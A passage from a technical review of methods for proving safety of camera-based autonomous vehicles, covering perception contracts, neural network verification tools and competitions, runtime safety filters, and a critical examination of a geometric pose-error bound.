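A linear regression on labelled images first gives the network's typical estimate for each true state in the cell. An optimiser then searches for the estimate closest to the typical one that would make the controller break the invariant. The contract accepts every estimate closer than that. Finally, the checking tool CBMC confirms that no accepted estimate makes the controller's C code break the invariant. The code is checked because it can differ from the formula it implements. For example, the programmers had to replace the arctangent to avoid dividing by zero.

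The images thus determine where the accepted region lies, and the safety requirement determines how large it is. The contract is sufficient by construction, and only conformance remains to be measured. For this, Hsieh and colleagues collected at least 300 test images per cell and counted the share p̂ of estimates that the contract accepts. If p is the true share, N the number of images and 1 − β the confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives

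p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With 300 images and 90% confidence, the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one.

In the version with 160 cells, conformance exceeded 90% in several cells. It was close to zero around the lane's centre, and also low where the vehicle was far from the centre and pointing away from it. The low figures at the centre came from the choice of invariant, which required a combined measure of distance and heading never to increase. A perfectly centred vehicle can satisfy that only if its estimate is exact. When the team required the measure only to stay below 1.27, conformance was no longer low at the centre. It remained low at the outer edges, where the vehicle really is in danger of leaving the lane. Conformance was higher on two-lane roads alone than on a mixture of two, four and six lanes. The method gave the same pattern for a robot that drives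 between crop rows 76 cm apart. That robot uses a different network and was tested in five simulated fields of corn and tobacco.

The accepted region is a disc around the typical estimate, so it leaves out many harmless estimates. Astorga and colleagues allow more complicated shapes by writing the contract as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on sums and differences of the true and estimated values. For the lane-keeping vehicle, they started from 24,144 simulated images, and a solver determined which of the network's estimates preserved the invariant. A learning program proposes a tree that accepts all the estimates that preserved it. The solver then looks for a pair of true and estimated values that the tree accepts but breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learning program adds the pair as a forbidden example and proposes a new tree.

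One of the resulting contracts covers a vehicle that is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre line and points 6° to 9° towards it. The contract limits only errors that make the vehicle appear further right, or turned further right, than it is. Errors in the other direction make the controller steer harder towards the centre. An estimate violates the contract if the position error in metres plus the heading error in radians is 0.415 or more. If the sum is below 0.163, the heading error need only be less than 0.132 radians, or 7.6°. Between these two sums, a further test applies.

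Astorga and colleagues compared contracts that refer only to the errors with contracts that refer to the true and estimated values separately. The table gives the number of cells for which they found a contract. These results use a relaxed invariant and, for the vehicle, allow any speed between 2.5 and 3 m/s. In a safe cell, every training image led to an acceptable command.

| Cells | Errors only | True and estimated values |
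|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping vehicle, safe cells | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Lane-keeping vehicle, other cells | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Crop-row robot, safe cells | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Crop-row robot, other cells | 4 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

This favours bounds that depend on the state, especially where the network is unreliable. But with the vehicle's speed fixed at 2.8 m/s, the team found contracts on errors alone for 38 of the 40 cells, compared with 33 for the more detailed form. The proofs also have a small gap, because the solver sometimes returned only false counterexamples and the team then accepted the contract.

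Finding a contract for one of the "other" cells does not make the vehicle safe there. The contract excludes the network's estimates on some training images because they would break the invariant, so the existing network is already known to violate the contract. Astorga and colleagues say that both machines are unsafe with their current networks. When the vehicle is near the edge of the road and facing outwards, LaneNet often fails and the controller drives off the road.

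To test whether the contracts fit new images, the team simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds each. The contracts with the relaxed invariant agreed with the solver about which estimates were harmless in 99.9% of cases in safe cells and 80% to 89% in the others. For the crop-row robot, the figures were 100% and 83% to 99%. These figures count a dangerous estimate that the contract rejects as agreement, so they are not conformance rates. The trees describe the harmless estimates better than discs do. On the lane-keeping problem, the discs accepted 95% of harmless training estimates in safe cells and 51% in the others, while the trees accepted almost all of them. The trees took more than 90 seconds per cell to compute, compared with about 5 seconds for the discs.

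### Narrowing the operating conditions

If the network's errors are larger than the controller tolerates, no contract can meet both obligations. An engineer can then improve the network, change the controller or claim safety for a narrower range of conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) automates the last option.

The main example is a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. It starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and descends at 3°. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. The brightness of the surroundings varies from 0.2 to 1.2 in the simulator's units, and the sun's angle from −6° to 34°.

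Here the algorithm sets the size of the accepted region from the data. It fits a typical estimate for each state and then a radius large enough to cover a chosen share of the samples. It then computes the reachable set, which is every state the aircraft could reach if its estimates satisfied the contract. If part of this set lies outside the boxes, the algorithm splits the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions in which the network does badly, and fits a new contract. If the aircraft would leave the boxes in every case, the algorithm reports a counterexample.

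Li, Yang and colleagues aimed for 90% conformance and used 40,000 samples. After 12 refinements, they had a contract with a measured conformance of 92.4% and a reachable set inside the boxes. They then simulated 30 landings in the remaining conditions, and all met the requirement. Eight of ten landings in the excluded conditions failed. The algorithm found a counterexample for a second set of starting positions, and all 30 simulated landings from those positions failed.

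Some of the excluded conditions were bright. With the sun at 14° to 23°, glare hid the runway points when the surroundings were bright, but sun at the same angles helped when the surroundings were dim. Separate limits on brightness and sun angle could not describe such a region, so an operator would have to specify the two together when writing down the operating conditions.

However, the proof requires every estimate to satisfy the contract, but the target allowed one in ten to violate it. In the 30 landings, 98.6% of the estimates satisfied it, and one aircraft left the computed reachable set without leaving the boxes. Thirty successes are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. A second study, of a drone flying through gates in fog and poor light, used a target of only 70% because the drone's perception was so sensitive. All 20 test flights inside the permitted conditions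 succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside them failed. The method clearly separates good conditions from bad ones, but at these conformance levels it does not prove that any particular landing is safe.

An invariant that keeps the aircraft inside a box does not guarantee that it returns to the right path after a disturbance. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, replace the invariant with a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the aircraft is from where it should be. A Lyapunov perception contract is sufficient if V falls for every accepted estimate until the aircraft reaches a target region. In the landing study, the target region is V ≤ 6.48, which corresponds to a position error of 3.6 m when the aircraft's orientation is correct.

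The target has to be a region because the controller cannot correct small deviations when estimation errors are large. If the error can be 5 m, an aircraft 4 m behind schedule may appear to be 1 m ahead, in which case the controller will slow it down. The algorithm divides the states into small cells and computes an upper limit on the rate of change of V in each. If any cell outside the target region has a limit that is not negative, the algorithm narrows the conditions and fits a new contract.

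Li, Ji and colleagues applied this to the simulated lighting conditions of the earlier study and to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, where they varied brightness from 0.6 to 1 and snow cover from 0 to 0.4. For both sources, the algorithm found a contract and a range of conditions under which the aircraft converges to its path. The range was again irregular in shape. The result still depends on conformance, which they estimate from samples.

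### From an estimate back to the true state

During operation, a vehicle knows its estimate x̂ but not the true state x, so it cannot check M(x, x̂). It can instead find all the true states for which its estimate would satisfy the contract. Miao and colleagues prove that if the network conforms to the contract, the true state always lies in this set. For example, under the contract d̂ ≤ d + 1, an estimate of 5 m means the wall is at least 4 m away. They use such sets to correct estimates while a car is driving.

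Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn the reverse relation directly. Their inverse contract is a small neural network that takes the estimate and the vehicle's own state and returns an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that should contain the true value. Training penalises ellipsoids that exclude the true value. It also penalises large ellipsoids, because a large enough one would always contain the true value.

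They tested it on a real quadcopter 36 cm across. The quadcopter had to find a landing pad by camera and switch off its motors inside a box measuring 10 by 10 by 5 cm. A motion-capture system tracked the quadcopter's position but was not synchronised with the camera, which caused most of the error. The team trained the inverse contract on 5,000 measurements. If the ellipsoid fits inside a box of the required size, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise it flies to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measures again.

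The quadcopter landed correctly in all ten trials with the inverse contract, but failed in nine when the same procedure instead used a tiny fixed ellipsoid around each raw estimate. Both cases used the same perception module, ordinary software that locates a printed marker on the pad. The quadcopter succeeded with the contract because it rejected poor measurements and took better ones from closer up, though nothing guarantees that the next measurement will be better.

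Sun and colleagues report that the ellipsoid missed the truth in 0.19% of test measurements. That figure is hard to reconcile with the roughly 300 measurements they describe, since one miss in 300 would be 0.33%. When they increased the camera's buffer from one to five in steps, which delayed the images further, the miss rate rose to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and 11.05%. The inverse contract was valid only for the delay in its training data, so anyone who relies on it has to treat the maximum delay as one of its conditions.

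The proven limit on the miss rate includes a term that grows with the ratio of network parameters to training samples. With about 10,000 parameters and 5,000 samples, that term is probably too large for the limit to be useful, so the evidence for the miss rate comes from the tests. The measured rate also depends on where the quadcopter flew while collecting data. An ellipsoid network that is right 99.8% of the time overall may do much worse in a corner of the room that the quadcopter rarely visited.

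### Conformance on a finite set of images

The same difficulty affects every contract in these studies. A solver can prove that a contract is sufficient for safety in all states, but testers can check whether the perception module conforms to it only on the images they have. The module can therefore satisfy the contract on every test image and still violate it on the road.

Even a high conformance rate leaves many violations. The model of the lane-keeping vehicle takes 20 steps per second, or 400 in a 20-second drive. If 99.9% of estimates satisfy the contract and errors are independent, about a third of such drives contain at least one violation. Real errors tend to cluster, because the same shadow or worn marking appears in many consecutive frames. Fewer drives then contain a violation, but the violations last longer, which makes them more dangerous. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading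 their conformance figures as probabilities that the vehicle is safe, because they sampled positions and environments uniformly, and vehicles on real roads encounter some far more often than others.

Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the contract was fixed before anyone collected the test images. Li, Yang and colleagues fitted their landing contract to the same samples on which they measured it, and removed conditions where the network did badly. The 98.6% in their later landings suggests that this did little harm, but a separate test set would show for certain. The conformance figure also applies only if conditions in service follow the same distribution as the samples, a larger limitation that they acknowledge.

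Astorga and colleagues argue that nobody can prove that a perception network conforms to its contract, because nobody can mathematically describe every image the world may produce. They present the contract as a conjecture about the network that guarantees safety if it holds and that further testing can support or refute. They recommend driving where enough instruments are available to measure the true state, and checking every estimate against the contract. Others can search for images that violate it.

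This concedes the objection, but it makes testing more informative, because a test at low speed can reveal an error that would be dangerous at a higher one. In one example, a vehicle is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, close to the middle lane and pointing towards it. LaneNet detects only two lanes, so the controller treats the vehicle as being in the left one and does not steer back. At low speed the invariant still holds, and a tester who watched only the vehicle's motion would see nothing wrong. At higher speed the same estimate breaks the invariant. The estimate violates the contract in both cases, because the contract allows only estimates that are safe at every speed in the model.

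In a later paper, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use sample runs to build a model of perception error that includes the uncertainty left by limited data, and derive a probability of safety from it. They then use data from the environment where the vehicle will operate to measure how well the test data match it and quantify how far the guarantee applies there.

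## Bounding how a network's output changes when its image changes

Neural network verification covers infinitely many images at once, but only images close to one that the engineer chooses. The engineer also sets an input-noise bound, for example that no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of the full brightness range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The verifier then computes a range and proves that the network's output stays inside it for every image within the bound. Tests of a perception contract can't do this, because they cover a finite set of images and even a small image has too many variants to try one by one.

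### A network with two neurons

Suppose a tiny network estimates the distance to a wall from two pixels. Let p and q be the changes in those pixels from a recorded image, in units of the noise bound, so that each lies between −1 and 1. The network computes, in metres,

a = max(0, p + q)

b = max(0, p − q)

d̂ = 5 + a + b

Engineers call the function max(0, z) a ReLU, and many image networks consist mostly of ReLUs and weighted sums. Both p and q are zero on the recorded image, so the estimate is 5 m.

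The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Both p + q and p − q lie between −2 and 2, so a and b lie between 0 and 2, and the estimate lies between 5 and 9 m. This range is sound, meaning that no permitted image can produce an estimate outside it. But it is too wide, because a and b can never both be 2. The neuron a reaches 2 only if q = 1, and b only if q = −1.

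Linear relaxation keeps track of such connections by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is never below 0 and never above (z + 2)/2. Adding the upper lines for a and b gives

a + b ≤ (p + q + 2)/2 + (p − q + 2)/2 = p + 2

The pixel q cancels out, and since p is at most 1, the estimate is at most 8 m. More generally, if z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. In a large network, a program combines these lines layer by layer until it has two linear functions of the pixels that bound the output from above and below. The best tools also adjust the slopes of the lower lines to make the final range as narrow as possible.

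Splitting into cases makes the range exact, because a ReLU is a straight line on each side of zero. If p + q is negative, a is 0 and the estimate is at most 7 m. If p + q is positive, a equals p + q, but the relaxed line for b still allows an estimate of 8 m, so this case has to be split again by the sign of p − q. The estimate is 5 + 2p if p − q is positive and 5 + p + q if it is negative. Neither can exceed 7 m, so the exact range is 5 to 7 m.

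Two neurons needed three cases, but 30 neurons could need more than a billion. Branch and bound, the standard way to limit this growth, splits one neuron at a time and drops a case as soon as its linear bounds meet the requirement. Proving that the estimate stays below 8.5 m would take no splits, while proving that it stays below 7.5 m would take all three cases. A verifier is complete if it can always settle the question given enough time. In practice, many hard problems reach the time limit first.

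### How large a network verifiers can handle

An annual competition runs the leading verifiers on shared problems with equal-cost hardware and fixed time limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, scored 3% less. The table gives the winner's results on some of the image networks.

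| Network | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

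The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many neurons can switch between their two cases within the noise bound. Some of the VGG16 problems, for example, disturb only a single pixel, which leaves most neurons on the same side of zero. For the TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and transformer problems, the proposers removed the easy ones beforehand, so the proportions are not success rates for ordinary images.

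Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but verification still takes time and the training may reduce the network's accuracy. Given 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier α,β-CROWN left 5% of 60,000 cases from six such networks undecided, and 14% for the worst network. The two networks trained for noise of 2/255 classified about 84% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the verifier certified 60% to 66%. For noise of 8/255, accuracy fell to 57% and the certified share to 35%. Training a perception network this way may therefore narrow its output range but make its ordinary errors larger.

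The transformers were the smallest networks in the table, yet the winner left more than a third of their cases undecided. A transformer uses attention layers, which calculate how much each part of the image should influence the others. These layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the image, then apply exponentials and a division. Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes it exactly linear on each side, but a product stays nonlinear however often its ranges are split, so linear bounds on it always leave a gap. If two numbers each lie between −1 and 1, the best linear upper bounds on their product can be too high by 1. Halving both ranges reduces that gap to a quarter but creates four cases. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of images correctly, so they are very unlike the networks in a modern vehicle.

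The proofs also depend on the verifier having no bugs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but the proposers had already removed almost every case with a known counterexample, so a false proof could go unnoticed among these cases. On other problems, ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers, while the winner gave one. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

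### Camera motion, blur and lighting

A per-pixel bound suits electronic noise in the sensor but not small rotations of the camera. If the camera's focal length is 500 pixels, a turn of 1° shifts the middle of the picture by about 9 pixels, so a pixel at the edge of a painted line can change from dark tarmac to white. A per-pixel bound wide enough to include this change would also allow every pixel to turn black or white independently, and hardly any network would have a useful output range over that set of images.

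Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, instead describe the images by the camera's movement. When a camera views a flat surface such as a traffic sign or a runway, a formula gives the place in the original image from which each pixel of the new image comes. For a sideways turn by the angle ψ, a pixel in column u comes from column

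u₀ = x_c + f (f sin ψ + (u − x_c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ)

where f is the focal length in pixels and x_c is the centre column. The brightness of each pixel is then a curve that depends only on ψ. The program samples this curve and fits straight lines above and below the samples. Because the curve might cross a line between two samples, the program uses a Lipschitz constant to limit how far it could cross, and moves the line by that amount. A verifier then takes the lines as its description of the permitted images.

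For networks that classify handwritten digits, this method proved the answer unchanged for 76% of 100 images under rotations of up to 1°, 25% under rotations of up to 5°, and none under rotations of up to 10°. For traffic signs, it certified no image under rotations of up to 5° or movements of up to 1 m, but many of those checks ran out of time, so some signs may have no counterexample. Durand and colleagues also tested a network that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible, and certified 16% of images for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. That network had no robustness training, but disturbances of this size are small for an aircraft on approach.

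Success rates can be much higher when the movements are much smaller. In the camera-motion problems that Ladner and colleagues report, the winning tool certified 93 of 100 indoor images, but the disturbances were movements such as 0.01 mm and rotations such as 0.00025°, much smaller than the motion of a camera on a vibrating vehicle.

Changes in light and weather have no such formula. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, start from one image and several altered versions of it, such as brighter, blurred or with dust on the lens. The permitted images are every blend of these, in proportions that add up to one. Blends cover a range of brightness or contrast exactly, and the verifier can describe them with one number per altered image instead of one per pixel. Blends represent moving shadows less well, because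 combining an image with a shadow on the left and one with a shadow on the right gives two faint shadows rather than one dark shadow in the middle.

Randomised smoothing, another approach to such changes, transforms the image at random many times, runs the network on every copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no transformation below a certain size will change it. *GSmooth* (2022) extended this to complex changes such as blur and pixelation, though it certified fewer images for most kinds of blur than for rotation. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) uses random changes that resemble the ways real images differ. On a task that labels each pixel of a face as a feature such as eye, lip or hair, it certified the correct label for 84% of pixels, compared with 27% for ordinary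 pixel noise at the same nominal strength. Smoothing works with networks too large for exact methods, but it estimates the margin from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence rather than certainty. The guarantee also applies to the majority answer, which takes many runs to compute.

### Keypoints, pose and detected objects

Most of these results concern classifiers, but a controller usually needs a position. Luo and colleagues verify a system that finds 23 known points on a parked aircraft in an overhead image and calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. They first work out how far each point may move in the image before the error in the calculated position or orientation exceeds its tolerance. For each point, the network produces a heatmap, a grid of scores whose highest value marks the point's location. The verifier has to prove that the highest value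 stays within the allowed patch of pixels for every blend of the images. To make this easier, Luo and colleagues replace one operation in the network with a simpler one and analyse which properties carry over to the original network.

Separate limits for each point are stricter than necessary. If all 23 points shift three pixels to the left, the aircraft merely appears slightly further left, but if the nose shifts left and the tail shifts right, it appears to have turned. A separate limit has to be small enough for the worst combination, so it also rejects harmless ones. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, therefore check all the points together. Their program computes a set that contains every heatmap the permitted images can produce, and searches it for one that would put the points in a forbidden combination. Finding none proves that no permitted image can produce such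 a combination. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, because the set also contains heatmaps that no permitted image produces. They report that the joint check certifies images at strict tolerances where separate checks fail.

For object detection, the 2026 competition used a cut-down version of YOLO on 52-by-52-pixel images. At least one box had to still report the same object with sufficient confidence under any noise within the bound. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases. This property guards against losing an object because of noise, but it does not limit how far the box may be from the object, so it cannot replace the error bound in a braking calculation.

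### A stable estimate can be wrong

Suppose the wall in the two-pixel example is really 3 m away. The verifier's calculation doesn't use the true distance, so its proof that the estimate stays between 5 and 7 m is still correct. But the rule v ≤ 0.5(d̂ − 2) permits 1.5 m/s on the undisturbed image and up to 2.5 m/s on a disturbed one, while the safe limit is 0.5 m/s.

To get from stability to an error bound, the engineer needs a limit e on the network's error on the undisturbed image. If r is the largest change in the estimate that the noise can cause, then

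error on the disturbed image ≤ r + e

In the example r is 2 m, so with e = 0.5 m the estimate would be within 2.5 m of the true value. The verifier provides r but not e. In Fremont and colleagues' noise-free taxiing simulations, r was zero, so e was the whole error.

For a single labelled image, the engineer can measure e directly. Luo and Liu do this within the proof by measuring how far each keypoint moves from its true position, not from the network's output on the original image. A network that is badly wrong about the original image then fails the check, however stable it is. But the result covers only images close to the labelled one. Within a second, a moving vehicle's camera records an image that differs from the labelled one by much more than 1/255 per pixel and has a different true state. Even certifying thousands of labelled images would leave out nearly all the images a vehicle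 meets in service.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, dealt with the problem by assuming that the network makes no error on an undisturbed image. They were among the first to propose a complete method for getting from image noise to safe control, in which a verifier computes the range of the network's estimate and a second program computes every state the machine could then reach. They tested the two steps on unrelated examples. The first was a small network that outputs 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones. Pixel noise of ±0.01 could change its output by about 0.1 on average and by up to 0.29. The second was an electric motor, which they could prove safe with estimation errors of up to 0.05 but not with errors of 0.1.

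### GUARDIAN

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) combines the two steps in one system that runs while the vehicle moves. It is designed for an attacker who can alter every pixel by up to ε. The true image must then lie within ε of the received image, so a verifier computes the range of estimates for all images within that distance. The system widens this range by e at both ends, and the result contains the true state as long as ε and e are correct. In the wall example with e = 0.5 m, the range of 5 to 7 m would become 4.5 to 7.5 m.

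The range goes to a safety filter that works with a function V instead of a control barrier function. V(x) is the smallest margin to the edge of the safe set that the vehicle will ever have if it starts at x, steers as well as possible and meets the worst possible disturbances. A program calculates it in advance on a grid of states from the equation

V(x) = min { c(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state) }

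Here c(x) is the present margin, u is the command and d is the disturbance, such as a gust of wind. If V(x) is zero or more, the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely. As the vehicle drives, the filter computes the lowest V that the controller's command could lead to from any state in the range. If this is at least zero, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise it substitutes the command that maximizes this lowest V.

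The worst case may still be negative after the substitution, for example if the range suddenly grows and part of it already lies off the runway. The proof covers this too, provided that near the edge the same direction of steering helps in every state in the range. If the aircraft is somewhere near the left edge, a full turn to the right is at least as good as whatever command its true state requires, so a true state that was safe remains safe, even if other states in the range were not. The condition fails when the range extends past both edges, or when the vehicle faces an obstacle it could pass on either side, which fits the tendency of such filters to get stuck there. The proof applies to systems with one command, or those that engineers can separate into parts with one command each.

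Rober and colleagues tested this on the small taxiing network. An attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway from the same starting state. The computed range extended past the edge for about 3 m of the aircraft's path, while the filter held a full right turn. The aircraft also stayed on the runway in 100,000 further simulated paths consistent with the computed ranges. Each step took 0.032 seconds on an ordinary processor, well within the 0.1-second time step.

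In a second test, a simulated vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks, which an attacker could falsify by up to 5 cm. The attack caused larger errors where the landmarks were badly placed. The computed ranges were wider there, so the filter kept the vehicle further from the boundary. Every run with this filter stayed safe, but some runs were unsafe with a filter that treated the estimate as exact. The smaller network needed only 0.0042 seconds per step.

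Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with barrier-function filters on a system with one state variable. When they doubled the measurement noise to 0.2, the optimisation in Dean and colleagues' filter had no solution at some steps, and Nanayakkara and colleagues' filter guaranteed only that the system would stay within an inflated safe set. GUARDIAN kept the system within the original limits. But its grid for V grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the verifier has to finish within every time step, which for now restricts the method to small networks.

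The guarantee still depends on e. Rober and colleagues assume that engineers determine e by calibration after training, but they report no such calibration for the taxiing network. If e is correct for clear afternoons and the aircraft taxies at dusk, the verifier may return an equally narrow range that doesn't contain the true position. Engineers therefore need another way to find a value of e that holds in all operating conditions.

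## Proving an error bound from the geometry of camera and scene

For some objects, geometry can provide the missing figure e, the network's error on undisturbed images. If an engineer knows the exact shape of an object and the optics of the camera, a program can compute the image the camera would take from any position. The engineer knows the true state for every computed image, and so can check an estimator over a whole region of states rather than around a few recorded photographs. This method also avoids per-pixel bounds, which *Verification of Visual Controllers* (2025) notes are far too loose for changes of camera angle.

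Road signs and runway markings suit this approach because they are flat and have known dimensions. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) uses it to bound the error of a network that estimates a camera's pose, meaning its position and three angles relative to the sign. Durand and colleagues also assume a flat sign, but they prove that a network's answer stays the same when the camera moves, whereas a proof for pose estimation has to show that the answer changes by the right amount.

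### Computing an image from a pose

The program describes the sign as a set of flat polygons and the camera as an ideal pinhole camera that produces black-and-white images. It moves each corner v of a polygon into the camera's coordinates and projects it:

λ = K(Rv + T)

R and T contain the rotation and position of the sign relative to the camera, and K contains the focal length and the centre of the image. Dividing the first two entries of λ by the third gives the column and row where the corner appears. The team's camera has pixels 0.015 mm wide and a focal length of 8 mm, or 533 pixels. A corner 1,000 mm away and 100 mm to the right of the camera's axis therefore appears 53 pixels to the right of the image's centre.

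The program then has to decide which pixels lie inside the projected polygon. Someone who walks round a convex polygon from corner to corner always has the inside on the same hand. For a pixel q and the edge from λ₁ to λ₂, the quantity

(λ₂ₓ − λ₁ₓ)(q_y − λ₁_y) − (λ₂_y − λ₁_y)(qₓ − λ₁ₓ)

is positive on one side of the edge and negative on the other. If it has the same sign for every edge, the pixel is inside and gets the value 1. Otherwise it gets 0.

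Numbers have the same sign exactly when the sum of their absolute values equals the absolute value of their sum. Since |a| = max(0, a) + max(0, −a), ReLUs can compute most of this test. Santa Cruz and colleagues call the result a geometric generative model. It has the structure of a neural network but needs no training, because all its weights come from the road sign and the camera. At 640 by 480 pixels, its largest layer has 6 million units for a road sign with 9 corners and 47 million for runway markings with 76. The team acknowledges that an ordinary graphics program could draw the same images, but they use the model's structure in later steps.

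No estimator can succeed if two distant poses produce the same image. The method therefore requires that any two poses with the same image be at most δ apart. The sign in the experiments is a triangle with its corners cut off, which looks the same after a turn of 120°, so the team limits the camera's angles to exclude such turns. δ cannot be zero, because pixels have a finite size. At 1,500 mm, one pixel covers 2.8 mm of the sign, and a smaller sideways movement may leave the image unchanged.

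### From a grid of poses to all poses

In the paper, the decoder is the image generator and the encoder is the network that estimates the pose. The team trains the encoder on computed images and tests it at every point of a regular grid of poses with spacing η. The largest error on the grid is ε. The theorem extends this result to the poses between grid points.

Let x be the true pose, x′ a grid pose within η of it, I(x) the image at x, and E the encoder. By the triangle inequality,

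|E(I(x)) − x| ≤ |E(I(x)) − E(I(x′))| + |E(I(x′)) − x′| + |x′ − x|

The last term is at most η, and the middle term is at most ε because x′ is on the grid. For the remaining term, the proof uses two Lipschitz constants. Moving from x to x′ changes the image by at most L_decoder · η, which changes the estimate by at most L_encoder times as much. To allow for other poses with the same image, the proof replaces x in this term by any pose within δ of it, so the distance grows to δ + η. Adding the three terms and rounding up slightly gives

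error ≤ (δ + η)(L_decoder · L_encoder + 1) + ε

If the constants are right, a finite test proves a deterministic error bound for infinitely many poses, rather than a conformance rate.

The road sign measures 14 by 16 inches, or about 36 by 41 cm, and the camera is 350 to 1,500 mm away. With steps of 50 mm and 5°, and without the poses from which part of the sign is out of view, the grid has 1.58 million poses. The largest errors on it were 375.4 mm and 15.98°. Santa Cruz and colleagues set δ to 0 and L_decoder to 1, and obtained 0.1651 for L_encoder. The bounds are therefore

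50 × (0.1651 + 1) + 375.4 = 433.7 mm

5 × (0.1651 + 1) + 15.98 = 21.8°

The grid has more than 5.7 million poses for a model of runway markings 30 cm wide, seen from 1,200 to 4,000 mm away. The largest errors were 1,963 mm and 24.5°, and L_encoder was 0.3976. The bounds are 2,033 mm and 31.5°.

The team then sampled 500,000 poses for each target and found every error within the bound. But they drew these poses from the same grids, so no error could have exceeded ε. The test therefore provides no evidence about poses between grid points, the only poses for which the theorem is needed.

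### Can the decoder have a Lipschitz constant?

The paper states that L_decoder is 1 but does not derive this value. No finite value can be right for a black-and-white image that changes at all. If the constant were 1 per millimetre, the images from two poses 0.9 mm apart would differ by less than one pixel. Since each pixel is either 0 or 1, those images would be identical. The camera could then travel between any two positions in 0.9 mm steps without the image ever changing. Smaller steps give the same contradiction for any larger constant. Santa Cruz and colleagues use the first half of this argument to prove that their object detector never misses the sign, so that proof has the same flaw.

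The constants also conflict with the measured errors. A product of 0.1651 means that when the camera backs away from 500 mm to 1,500 mm, the estimate can change by at most 165 mm. The true distance changes by 1,000 mm, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong by 417 mm or more, yet the largest error on the grid was 375 mm. An estimate that follows the true distance has to change by about 1 mm for each millimetre the camera moves, so the product should be around 1 or higher. A product of 1 would raise the bound to 475 mm, and a product of 5 to 675 mm.

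The proof only needs a limit on how much the image can change between a grid pose and the poses around it, not a Lipschitz constant for the decoder. A program can compute this limit from geometry by counting the pixels that the sign's edges might sweep across. The count would have to cover changes of position and angle together, because turning the camera also alters the image from which the network estimates position. The published calculation treats them separately. Until someone does the combined count, 433.7 mm is a measured maximum of 375.4 mm plus an unproven allowance for the gaps in the grid.

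The value δ = 0 is based on a check that no two images on the grid were identical, which does not cover pairs of poses between grid points. The paper describes a way to bound δ over the whole region, by calculating how far the sign's corners must move in the image when the pose changes, but the team used the grid instead. This gap has a limited effect, since a δ of 10 mm would increase the sign's bound by only 12 mm. The triangle inequality also does not need δ, because its first term can compare the image at x directly with the image at x′. If distant poses looked alike, the network would confuse them, which would normally produce a large ε.

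### Whether 434 mm is tight enough

If the estimated distance from the camera to the sign is 500 mm, a bound of 434 mm allows a true distance between 66 mm and 934 mm. That range would be of little use to a robot that had to stop in front of the sign. The runway bound is almost seven times the width of the model markings.

Most of the bound comes from the network's errors. The median position error for the sign was only 57 mm, but a worst-case bound depends on the largest error. Halving the grid spacing would remove just 29 mm from the bound and multiply the number of poses by 64, since a pose has six dimensions. At the reported speed of 287 images a second, generating the images would then take four days instead of an hour and a half. Better training would help more, but it may conflict with the need for a small L_encoder. A penalty during training and the restriction of every weight to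 between −0.05 and 0.05 kept that constant low, but they may have made the network less accurate.

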